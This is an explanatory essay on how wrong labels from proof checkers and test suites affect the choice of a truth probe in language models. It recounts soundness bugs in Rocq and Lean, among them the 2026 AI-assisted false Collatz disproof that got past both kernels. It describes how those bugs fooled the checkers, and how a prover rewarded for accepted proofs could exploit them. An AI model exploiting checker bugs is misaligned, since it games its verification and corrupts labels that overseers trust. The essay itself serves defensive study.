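# Wrong labels from proof checkers and program tests, and how they affect the choice of a truth feature

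## Checkers, trusted labels and candidate truth features

A proof checker is a program that decides whether a formal proof follows the rules of its logic. A test suite is a set of trial runs that checks whether a piece of software gives the outputs it should. Mathematicians and programmers use these tools to catch their own mistakes, and developers of language models use them to score answers in bulk, because no person has to understand the answers. Researchers who study the inside of language models would like to find a signal in a model's internal numbers for "this statement is true", and to confirm that they have found one, they need statements whose truth they already know. On questions that no human can judge, a proof checker or test suite may be the only source of these trusted labels, which are verdicts of true or false that the researchers take as correct, even though some of them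 are wrong.

### Searching for truth without labels

At each layer, a language model turns a text into long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. The usual way to build a truth probe is to fit it to statements labelled true or false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

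The method starts from a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model processes both versions. From each set of activations the researchers subtract the average for that answer word, so that the probe cannot simply pick up on the final "Yes" or "No". The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training adjusts the probe (never the model) to make this sum small across all questions:

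(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, so a probe could minimize it by answering 0.5 to everything. The right-hand term penalizes this. A probe with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 scores 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that always answers 0.5 scores 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe fitted to the right answers gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real ones. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. They caution that correctly answered examples had a similar effect, so the prefix may have confused the model rather than misled it.

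The formula does not determine which end of the scale means "true", because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ does not change the sum. Even if the search has found truth, someone still has to choose between the two readings. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading scored better on the test questions, although they also sketch a way to choose without labels.

The best case is not guaranteed, because the formula fits any yes-no property of a question equally well, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). For example, let h be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two outputs add up to one, and one of them is zero, so both terms of the formula are zero. The same holds for any other yes-no property h.

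The theorem shows that such probes would be optimal but not that training will find them, so the paper also reports experiments. In one, the word "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Accuracy on whether the review was positive dropped to 50%, which is chance, and a substantial number of CCS runs learned to separate the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment, though the paper acknowledges that they may only have registered whether two words in the prompt matched. In a subtler version, Alice answered correctly on every topic except companies. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, then predicted her answers, including the wrong ones about companies. A probe fitted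 to correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the information was in the activations, but the label-free search had found a more prominent feature.

### A short list and a few labels

Collin Burns, who co-led the CCS work, argued in late 2022 that a model would hold some truth-like features besides truth itself, but few enough for a researcher to list them all and then identify the right one. Each feature on that list is a candidate truth feature, meaning a direction or readout in the activations that might represent whether a statement is true. Farquhar and colleagues replied that they expect the list to be long, because features that track superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people help a model predict internet text.

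Even a long list of candidates can be narrowed quickly if it includes truth and the labels are right. A correct label on a question that splits the remaining candidates evenly removes half of them, so ten well-chosen labels could in principle reduce a thousand candidates to one. A wrong label used this way removes truth from the list. The proposal therefore needs reliable labels and a list that includes truth, and both are open to doubt.

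Doubt about the list has grown since 2023. *Internal coherence maximization*, a newer label-free method, searches for a set of true/false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a test that the method was expected to fail, in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. The search does not find a concept that is not prominent in the model, and nobody knows in advance whether truth about very hard questions will be prominent.

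Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on more realistic distractions. In one test, the model had to tell right from wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points and a change of tense by less than two, which is consistent with the idea that more prominent distractions do more harm. On a set of political claims, nearly every method followed a claim's political leaning more closely than its factual correctness, even when the prompt asked about correctness.

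They also tried something close to the short-list idea, combining 128 or 256 probes weighted by how well each did on an easy labelled task (comparing numbers). This helped against some distractions, but not reliably. The result is evidence against using labels from easy questions, though it doesn't show how well labels on the hard questions would work, and a checker might supply those. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for using both coherence and labels. It treats coherence as a constraint that keeps a model from overfitting a limited set of labels, and classes the whole procedure as semi-supervised.

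The evidence is mixed on whether there is a single truth feature to find. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives some evidence for one, since probes trained on plain factual statements carried over to multiple-choice questions and summaries. However, only 64% of the answers that one such probe classed as true were correct. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) replicated a finding that truth shares a subspace of the activations with polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated), so two candidate features may lie close together. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and that changing the instructions alters them. Checkers mostly label mathematics and programs, so the feature that best fits their labels may not be the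 one that tracks truth about history or medicine.

The choice of questions also matters. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit is always the answer the task prescribes, so a probe fitted only to those trials could be tracking either, and more ally trials would not help determine which. Using a version of Gemma-2-9B that always lied to rivals, Jayabahu measured how well probes ranked true bits on rival trials, on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is exactly backwards. The probe fitted to ally trials scored 0.006, while one fitted to both kinds of trial scored 1.000.

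That second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have read a stored copy of the bit, since the prompt states it. In two other trained models, the ally-fitted probe did well on rival trials (0.815 and 0.969), so ambiguous labels sometimes lead to the right reading, but only by luck. Only disagreement questions, on which two candidates give different answers, can distinguish between them. In the Alice experiment, a single correct label on a company could have separated her opinion from the truth, while a thousand on films and animals would not have.

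### What the checkers check

A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean or Rocq, is a program that checks every step of mathematics written in a formal language by a person or another program. The work begins with a formal statement, such as "for all natural numbers m and n, if m is even and n is even, then m + n is even." A proof supplies numbers a and b with m = a + a and n = b + b, then shows that m + n = (a + b) + (a + b). Other tools help to write the proof, but a small part of the system, called the kernel, checks the finished proof against the rules of the logic.

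An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, and users can declare more. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. An unfamiliar name on the list means the theorem holds only if that extra assumption is sound.

The worst failure of a proof assistant is to accept a proof of False, a contradiction, because every statement can then be proved. For example, multiplying 0 = 1 by n gives 0 = n for every n, so all numbers are equal and every equation holds, and the rules of logic extend this to all other statements. The cause can be a false axiom or a soundness bug, which is a fault that lets the system accept a proof of a false statement. The system can then accept a "proof" of a claim and a "proof" of its negation, so the label depends on which one somebody looked for.

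The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to be valid. An independent checker, a second kernel written separately by other people, reduces reliance on any one program. The Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI". The tool builds the proof in isolation, confirms that it proves the statement in a file the user trusts, and can recheck it with nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust. The two kernels could still share a fault, and the statement in the trusted file could be the wrong one.

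A test suite checks a program only on the inputs that somebody thought to include. To test a program that should return the largest number in a list, a programmer might give it the list 3, 9, 4 and compare the output with the expected output, 9. Suppose the program starts from zero and replaces that value whenever a number in the list is larger. It passes this test and every other test whose list includes a positive number, but given −5 and −2, it returns 0 instead of −2. A proof about the program could cover all lists.

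Someone also has to know the right outputs, which is trivial when the task is to find the largest of three numbers. For a hard problem, the expected outputs usually come from a reference program that the problem's author believes to be correct, and if that program has a fault, the test suite will reject correct programs. Software engineers call the difficulty of knowing the right outputs the oracle problem. It applies in full to questions beyond human judgement, where a test suite can help only if checking an output is much easier than producing it. Sorting meets this condition, since anyone can confirm that a list is in order and still has all its entries.

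### From question to label

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, trace the steps from a mathematical problem in ordinary language to a reported score in Lean. They point out that the kernel gives certainty about only one step, that the proof establishes the formal statement. People have to check the steps before and after it by other means. Evaluating programs with tests involves similar steps, but a test suite is a less reliable check than the kernel.

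| Stage | Fault with a proof assistant | Fault with a test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The problem is ambiguous, or its source contains an error | The task description leaves out a requirement |
| Formal statement or specification | The statement is misformalised: it does not say what the question asks | The tests miss cases, or expect a wrong output |
| Proof or program | The proof has a gap or uses an added axiom | The program fits the tests but not the task |
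| Checker | The kernel or the software around it has a bug | The test software crashes, or runs the program in the wrong environment |
| Label | A script records "no proof found" as "false" | A script records a time-out as a wrong answer |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that most defects in formal benchmarks arise when a problem is translated into a formal statement. These defects can make a label wrong in either direction, since a statement that omits part of the question may be easier to prove than the original, and a garbled one may have no proof.

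A search that ends without a proof shows only that this search failed. The Lean Language Reference illustrates this with a tactic (an automatic proof tool) called `decide`. On the claim that 1 is not equal to 1, `decide` fails and reports that it has proved the claim false. On a claim about an unspecified proposition, it fails because its calculation gets stuck, which doesn't show whether the claim is true or false. Labeling a statement "false" requires a proof of its negation. If neither the statement nor its negation has been proved, it should get no label, and for some statements of arithmetic neither proof exists. A pipeline that turns failed searches into negative labels will make most of its errors on true statements that are hard to prove, which are the questions people wanted a checker for.

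A proof of the negation can also give a wrong label if the claim was formalised incorrectly. For example, the claim that every positive whole number is at least 1 is true, but Lean's natural numbers start at 0. If the person who formalises the claim forgets to exclude zero, the formal version is false, the kernel correctly accepts a proof of its negation, and the true claim is labelled "false".

With tests, by contrast, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. One failed test shows that a program is wrong, as long as the expected output is right and the test software worked. A program that passes every test may still be wrong on inputs that weren't tested.

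### Three error rates

A checker's *false accept rate* is the share of wrong submissions that it accepts, and its *false reject rate* is the share of correct submissions that it rejects. The *label error rate* is the share of issued labels that are wrong, which depends on both of those rates and on how many of the submissions were correct. People often quote one of these three rates as if it were another.

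For example, a test suite with a false accept rate of 5% and a false reject rate of 10% might check 1,000 programs, labeling those it accepts "correct" and those it rejects "incorrect". A weak model might get 100 of the 1,000 programs right, and a strong model 900.

| | Weak model: 100 right, 900 wrong | Strong model: 900 right, 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs accepted | 45 | 5 |
| Right programs rejected | 10 | 90 |
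| Label error rate, all labels | 5.5% | 9.5% |
| Wrong labels among "correct" | 45 of 135 (33%) | 5 of 815 (0.6%) |
| Wrong labels among "incorrect" | 10 of 865 (1.2%) | 90 of 185 (49%) |

Both columns use the same test suite. A third of the "correct" labels on the weak model's answers are wrong, and about half of the "incorrect" labels on the strong model's answers are wrong. For anyone who keeps only the accepted answers, as a proof pipeline does when it issues no negative labels, the relevant figure is in the fourth row, not the third.

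A checker's false accept rate also depends on what counts as a wrong submission. A sound kernel has a false accept rate of zero if submissions are judged against the formal statement. If they are judged against the original question, the kernel makes a false accept whenever it passes a valid proof of a misformalised statement that answers the question wrongly. Only correctness on the original question matters when choosing a truth feature, and only the labels on questions where the candidates disagree affect the choice. For example, if 10 of 1,000 labels are wrong, the label error rate is 1%. But if two candidates disagree on only 20 of those questions and all 10 errors are among them, half of the labels that decide the choice are wrong.

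## Seven proofs of a contradiction in Rocq

A kernel rejects every invalid proof only if it has no soundness bugs. In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 search several kernels for such bugs for about 72 hours, using lists of past bugs and tips from experts. It found seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean (a Lean kernel written in Lean) and none in the official Lean kernel.

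The counts do not rank the systems by safety. Stérin cautions that the tips for Rocq were more precise than the others, which gave the search an advantage there. Finding nothing in 72 hours is also weak evidence that a kernel is sound. The Lean developers' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 that exploited a bug in the official Lean kernel.

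The seven proofs may not come from seven separate mistakes in the code. According to Rocq Prover's changelog, a single kernel change by Yann Leray closed three bug reports. At least one of the three was Stérin's, since VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* credits him and Jonathan Brossard with finding the fault behind it. The fix came quickly, in version 9.2.0, which Rocq Prover's *Release of Rocq 9.2.0* (2026) dates to 30 March.

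Most of the seven proofs exploited bugs in two parts of Rocq, the check that recursive definitions terminate and the module system. Years earlier, when Rocq was still called Coq, a contributor to the forum thread *What do you think of axioms?* wrote that old critical bugs might remain in advanced uses of the termination check and odd uses of modules. In another thread, *Coq trusted kernel code size*, a developer who reviews the kernel called the modules "fuzzy".

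### Why recursive functions have to stop

A recursive function is one whose definition refers to the function itself. For example, two rules define doubling: double(0) = 0, and double(n + 1) = double(n) + 2. Computing double(3) requires double(2), which requires double(1), which requires double(0), and the first rule gives double(0) directly.

With the definition f(n) = f(n) + 1, computing f(0) requires first computing f(0), so the computation never ends. In an ordinary programming language, the worst result is a program that hangs. In a proof assistant, proofs can also use the definition as an equation, and the declared type of f guarantees that f(0) is a natural number. Subtracting f(0) from both sides of f(0) = f(0) + 1 then gives 0 = 1, a contradiction.

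The danger extends beyond arithmetic because a proof in Rocq is itself a kind of program. A proof by induction is a recursive function that proves a statement for n + 1 by calling itself to get the proof for n. If Rocq accepted functions that never stop, somebody could "prove" any claim by a circular argument, using a function that calls itself to get the proof of that same claim.

No program can decide for every function whether it terminates. Rocq's termination check, called the guard checker, therefore applies a stricter rule that is easier to verify. Each recursive call must receive a piece of the original input, as `double` does when it goes from n + 1 to n. Since a finite input can be taken apart only finitely many times, such a function must stop.

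Applied literally, the rule would exclude many harmless functions. For example, these two rules divide a number by n + 1 and round up, if subtraction stops at zero:

div(0, n) = 0

div(k + 1, n) = div(k − n, n) + 1

So div(6, 2) calls div(3, 2), which calls div(0, 2), and the answer is 2. The function always stops, but k − n is computed by another function, so it isn't visibly a piece of k + 1. To accept the definition, the guard checker has to examine how subtraction works and confirm that its result is always a piece of its first input. Allowances like this make Rocq more convenient but also complicate the guard checker.

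The fault described in VulnCheck's notice came from one such allowance. Suppose a function is given 10 and passes 9 to a helper. If the helper passes the 9 along unchanged in all its own calls, the number stays below 10, and the helper may safely call the outer function on it. So the guard checker looks for parameters that never change. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the code inspected only the calls that a function makes to itself. If two helpers called each other and neither called itself, the code found no calls to inspect and classified every parameter as unchanging. One helper could then raise the 9 back to 10 when calling the other, and the outer function would run on 10 again, endlessly.

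The result was a value equal to its own successor, just as in the toy definition of f. The proof of False that followed used no axioms and no unsafe settings. Rocq's Print Assumptions command, the equivalent of Lean's command for listing axioms, reported nothing suspicious. An audit of a proof's axioms cannot detect this kind of fault, because the mistake is in the kernel's rule for accepting definitions.

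This bug entered with version 8.20. Another, which VulnCheck credits to Stérin and Brossard, affected every version before 9.2.0. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* explains that a recursive function could pass itself to a second recursive function, which then called it on a value that was not a piece of the original. The guard checker missed this call because it did not follow the function through a recursive one. When the second function was not recursive, the checker unfolded its definition, found the call and rejected the code. This time the contradiction was a type equal to its own negation, in effect a statement P that holds exactly when P does not hold.

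Leray found another guard-checker fault, which remained in the March release. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* describes a demonstration that converts data from one type to an equal type. The conversion alters the guard checker's record of which parts of the data count as pieces, and nothing rechecks that record. Unlike the proof behind CVE-2026-72703, this demonstration assumes two axioms. Both are consistent with Rocq's logic, so a careful auditor who saw them listed might reasonably approve them.

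### Modules and universe levels

A module is a package of definitions and proofs with an interface that lists what the package provides. Modules let people write a theory once and use it many times. For example, someone might prove facts about sorting for any type with an ordering, then apply them to numbers by supplying a module for numbers. A theory that takes another module as input is called a functor.

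When a user applies a functor, Rocq has to check that the supplied module matches the interface, then copy definitions without losing any conditions attached to them. Either step can go wrong. According to Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, the developers' public list of serious bugs, the matching step in versions 8.11.0 to 8.18.0 treated built-in operations as equal to anything an interface specified. Rocq could then accept a module whose definition differed from the one in the interface.

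A fault in the copying step affects universe levels, another safeguard against contradiction. Naive set theory was contradictory because it allowed the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself exactly when it isn't. To block such constructions, Rocq assigns types to numbered levels and checks that no definition refers to its own level in a circular way. Users can turn this check off to experiment, and Print Assumptions is supposed to flag everything that depends on the unchecked part. However, certain functors drop the flag when they copy a definition. VulnCheck notes that Print Assumptions doesn't report a contradiction imported this way, although coqchk, a separate program that rechecks compiled Rocq files, rejects it.

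A related bug leaves the universe check off when it should be back on. If a module disables the check only for its own contents, Rocq restores the setting when the module ends, but the kernel uses a second copy of the setting, which stays disabled. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026), Rocq then reports that the check is on when a user asks, while the kernel continues to accept contradictory definitions. The notice listed no fix in August 2026. Red Hat Bugzilla's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) records that Fedora, a Linux distribution, closed its ticket for the bug on 6 October with packages of Rocq 9.3.0.

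### Twenty years of critical bugs

The edition of *critical-bugs.md* that came with Coq 8.20 covers bugs found since version 8.0, from 2004 to 2024. Not counting one bug that the developers think nobody could exploit, it has 55 entries, 49 for fixed bugs and six for unfixed ones, or fewer than three a year on average. Stérin's search produced seven proofs of False in three days, and at that average rate the list took about two and a half years to gain seven entries.

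The comparison makes the search look somewhat more effective than it was. The search started from material that included bugs people had already found and understood, while the list came from part-time scrutiny and accidents. The two counts also use different units, because several proofs can share one cause, and some entries on the list describe crashes or memory errors that nobody had turned into a proof of False. Still, the search took only days, and its results led the developers to change the kernel.

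The bugs Stérin found were also in different parts of Rocq from the older ones. The largest group on the list, 19 of the 49 fixed bugs, concerns the code that checks whether two expressions have the same value, particularly two fast versions of it that compile expressions first. In one case, the compiler translated the Greek letter α and the plain-text name `__U03b1_` into the same name, which made it possible to identify True with False. Only five of the 55 entries concern the termination check, and eight concern the module system. The tips may explain part of the shift, because experts who distrusted those two parts could direct the model to them.

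People had also been finding termination bugs without Stérin's search. Version 9.1.0, from September 2025, fixed at least three ways of deriving a contradiction through the guard checker, according to Rocq Prover's changelog. The August 2026 notices should not count as new discoveries, because the dates of such notices reflect when they were filed. OSV published both of its notices on 24 August, but developers had already fixed one of the two bugs in March, and the other, the functor bug that drops the flag, was on the 2024 list as a bug dating back to version 8.6.

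Isabelle, a proof assistant that Lawrence Paulson created in the 1980s, has a shorter record of soundness faults. In *Broken proofs*, Paulson recounts faults from 2005, 2015 and 2025. In the 2015 case, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle accepted a circular pair of definitions. Let c be the claim that a type T has at least two different elements, and let T consist of the truth values True and c. If c is true, T has only one element, so c is false. If c is false, T has two elements, so c is true. Isabelle checked for circular definitions among constants, but this circle passed through a type.

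The gap between the three faults Paulson reports in twenty years and Rocq's 55 entries may not reflect a large difference in quality, because Paulson describes notable cases while Rocq's developers log everything that might matter, including bugs that need a specially written plug-in. Neither record comes from a search as deliberate as Stérin's.

### Paulson's claim and the honest user

Paulson also writes that he knows of no soundness bug that had practical consequences. He has long held this view. In a mailing-list discussion with Schmalz and others, he wrote that he had "never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs", although he had seen plenty spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties.

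Rocq's list is a fair test of the claim because the developers often estimate how likely a user is to trigger a bug by accident. Many of the estimates support Paulson. The developers call one bug "unrealistic to be exploited by chance" and say that several others are unlikely to be triggered by chance. A few entries fit his claim less well. In versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2, a multiplication error made every computation with a certain library of large numbers wrong on 32-bit computers, and the developers rated the risk as critical. Enrico Tassi discovered another bug, in how Rocq stored universe conditions for modules, by running coqchk on the Mathematical Components library, a large body of real mathematics. Honest work has therefore come close to these faults, but Paulson's claim is about actual damage, and the list doesn't name a theorem that anyone had to withdraw.

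Any damage would probably also have come to light, because people who maintain a library of proofs recheck it with each new version of the proof assistant. If a proof depended on a bug, it would stop passing after the developers fixed the bug. Proofs that nobody maintains aren't rechecked, but important results tend to be in libraries that people use. So Paulson's claim holds up well for honest users.

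It holds up because mathematicians usually formalise a theorem after they have an ordinary proof of it, so they have independent grounds to believe the result and would be suspicious of a surprising one. They also write definitions for a purpose, and have no reason to build two helpers that call each other in the way that confuses a guard checker. Tjark Weber made a similar point in a thread with Makarius, Isabelle's lead developer, about the 2015 fault. He observed that proof assistants had evolved among users who typically act in good faith.

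A search that is rewarded whenever the kernel accepts a proof lacks these protections. It may be working on statements that nobody understands, so a false conclusion would surprise no one. It makes far more attempts than a person could, and training reinforces every accepted proof, even one that exploits a bug. Above all, a search that has learned to derive a contradiction can reuse it to prove any statement, whereas a bug that invalidates one step of a proof written in good faith does limited harm. Rating a bug "unlikely by chance" is therefore the wrong way to measure its risk for such a system.

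It is unclear how soon a prover would learn this. Stérin's model had been told to look for bugs and had help, and a prover trained only to get theorems accepted might never come across one. As of 21 November 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) listed no known exploitation of the bug that Leray found. But that kind of record tracks attacks on computer systems, so it would not normally include a bad proof from a training run. According to the same entry, demonstration code is public. A model that had read such code could use the bug without having to discover it, if its proofs were checked by an unpatched version of Rocq.

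Even rare use of a bug can make many labels wrong when the prover finds few proofs without it. The table uses invented numbers for a prover that is given 1,000 statements, half true and half false, and uses a bug on 2% of those it can't prove otherwise. It compares easier questions, where the prover can prove 100 of the 500 true statements without the bug, with harder ones, where it can prove only 10.

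| | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| True statements with an honest proof | 100 | 10 |
| True statements "proved" through the bug | 8 | 10 |
| False statements "proved" through the bug | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong labels among those marked "true" | 10 of 118 (8%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |

The prover cheats at the same rate in both columns, but questions beyond human judgement are likely to resemble the right-hand one.

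Some of this damage can be undone. Once the developers have fixed a bug, rerunning the stored proofs on the new version exposes those that depended on it, which is how maintained libraries have stayed free of such proofs. Anyone who uses a kernel to produce trusted labels would therefore have to keep the proofs as well as the verdicts. After the next release, they might have to withdraw a label and any choice of truth feature that depended on it.

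## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean

In July 2026, an invalid Lean proof passed both the official kernel and nanoda, even though the two had no bug in common. Nanoda is the main independent checker, meant to catch errors that the kernel misses.

The proof concerned the Collatz conjecture, which has been open for almost a century. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we keep applying the same rule, which is to halve the number if it is even, and to multiply it by three and add one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. A disproof has to show that some starting number never reaches 1.

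On 25 July, the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It left no step unproved, and Lean's axiom command listed no axioms. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a kernel bug, reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the bug as issue 14576. The developers pushed a fix one hour after the report, and Joachim Breitner, another Lean developer, reviewed it, according to a postmortem by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, that skybrian quotes at length on the discussion site Tildes. The corrected version came out the same day, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, told a security mailing list on 2 August that no stable release had the fix, but 4.32.2 had already been out for five days.

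The Collatz conjecture is still open, so nobody knows whether the label "false" would have been wrong. It would have been worthless in either case, because Kumar could have "proved" the conjecture by the same method.

### An argument that the kernel never checked

Many types in Lean are inductive, meaning their definitions list every way to build a member. For instance, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. A definition is nested if the new type appears inside another type. For example, if a tree is defined as a node with a list of smaller trees, the definition is nested because the type of trees appears inside the type "list of trees".

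The kernel turns a nested definition into a simpler one before checking it. It replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type that works like a list but holds only trees. It generates this type by copying the definition of lists and writing "tree" wherever that definition mentions the type of its items. It then treats trees and tree-lists as two types that refer to each other.

The bug involved phantom parameters, the developers' term for parameters that a definition never mentions. Suppose a type of parcels has two parameters, the type of the contents and a number for the address, but a parcel stores only its contents. If a tree contains parcels of trees with address 7, the auxiliary type stores a tree and omits the 7. The kernel checked the auxiliary type but not the expression it had replaced, so it never checked the 7. Somebody could therefore replace the 7 with an ill-typed expression,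 one that applies an operation to the wrong sort of thing, such as "the first component of the number 5". The logic guarantees consistency only for well-typed expressions, and according to the postmortem, an ill-typed one in this position was enough to derive False.

Kumar's proof triggered the bug through a metaprogram, which is code that runs while Lean builds a project and can send a definition straight to the kernel. An ordinary definition typed into a file could not have triggered it, because Lean's frontend, the part that reads source code, checks every argument, including those for phantom parameters, and would have reported an error. Mathematicians routinely use metaprograms for notation and automatic tactics, so banning them would disrupt their work.

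De Moura calls the fault an implementation bug rather than a hole in Lean's theory, which does require a check on those arguments. The effect was the same for a user who relied on the verdict. Brossard built a demonstration that proved 0 = 1 with the kernel at its strictest setting. An audit of axioms found nothing, as with the Rocq bug in mutually recursive helpers.

### How comparator and nanoda protect a label

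The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. A malicious metaprogram can use simpler methods than exploiting a kernel bug, such as changing how Lean interprets the theorem, adding a theorem without sending it through the kernel, or tampering with files on the user's computer. The comparator tool blocks these methods by building the proof in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, and exporting the result as data that contains no executable code. The official kernel, nanoda or both then check the exported proof outside the sandbox, where comparator also compares the exported theorem with the one in the user's trusted file.

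The developers had fixed a similar bug, issue 14484, six days before the Collatz bug. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. It too let a metaprogram get a proof of False accepted, but according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator users were not exposed, because the kernel that gives the verdict runs separately and receives only data.

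The Collatz bug did affect them. The ill-typed expression was part of a definition, so it went into the export with the rest of the proof, and the official kernel failed to detect it a second time.

The developers then found and fixed more bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists twelve changes to the kernel, including the two July fixes. It classes five as fixes for soundness bugs and a sixth as a fix for a possible one. Only two of those bugs affected comparator users, the Collatz bug and one in how the kernel recognised certain universe levels. Based on the developers' accounts, the table shows whether a proof that exploited each bug could pass.

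| Bug | Ordinary Lean build | Comparator with the official kernel only | Comparator with nanoda added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 14484, fixed 22 July | Yes | No | No |
| Issue 14576 (Collatz), fixed 28 July | Yes | Yes | Only if nanoda was out of date |
| Universe-level bug, fixed in 4.33.0 | Yes | Yes | No |

The sandbox and the export are therefore no help against some kernel bugs. For those, comparator's users depend on the second kernel.

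### Two bugs in one proof

De Moura had argued in March 2026 that a proof that exploits a bug in one kernel fails in another. In slides presented in June, Lean (2026) similarly argued that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. This had already happened in 2022, when nanoda caught an arithmetic bug in the official kernel. If only one of two kernels miscalculates a product, they will disagree about any proof that relies on the wrong answer.

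Lean's official kernel and nanoda, a checker written by Chris Bailey, both accepted the false Collatz proof. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, and it did check the arguments of phantom parameters. But it had a different bug in handling projections, which take one component out of a structure, such as the 3 out of the pair (3, 5). Lean's internal format records the name of the structure's type with each projection, and nanoda did not check that name, so it accepted some ill-typed projections.

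Kumar's proof put such a projection in the argument that the official kernel ignored, so that kernel accepted the definition without checking the projection. A week-old version of nanoda did check the projection and accepted it.

The official kernel's bug was unusually easy to combine with other bugs. It left a space that could hold any expression, so someone writing a proof could fill it with whatever the other checker would wrongly accept. A proof that relied on an arithmetic bug would pass both kernels only if they made the same error in the same calculation.

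In November, Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* still gave the usual argument that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. The Lean manual makes the same assumption when it lists what comparator users still have to trust, including that no implementation bug affects all the checkers at once. No single bug did in July, but the invalid proof passed anyway because it used a different bug in each checker. It is much easier for an attacker to find two such bugs and a proof that uses both than to find the same bug introduced independently by two teams.

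De Moura replies that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the proof relied on a different bug in each of two kernels, but that users need current versions of both. He is right about this proof, since an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report.

Whether the reply holds for the next proof depends on how the model came to use the nanoda bug. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. If it had, updating the software promptly would be a good defence, because the bug was already known. Breitner suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find this bug, which would explain why two people came across it at about the same time. Stérin's search in March, which found two proofs of False in nanoda within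 three days, makes this explanation plausible. If Breitner is right, updates are not a sufficient defence, because they cannot protect against a bug that only the prover knows about.

Adding a third kernel would not necessarily have helped. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code. The three programs were written in three languages but provided only two independent checks of inductive types. The chance that two checkers err together depends on how reliable each one is alone, how much code or design they share, and how hard somebody searches for a way to make both fail.

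### How long an invalid proof can go unnoticed

Experts needed three days to explain the Collatz disproof, even though they had good reason to look for a flaw. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong signed by Max and Thomas, points out that anyone who reviewed the proof, including the language model Claude, could tell that it was a cheat. Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether a harder case will appear within a year of their post. Max wins if an AI-generated Lean proof of an apparently significant result passes comparator and experienced Lean programmers take at least 48 hours to find the flaw, which may be a bug or a subtly wrong statement.

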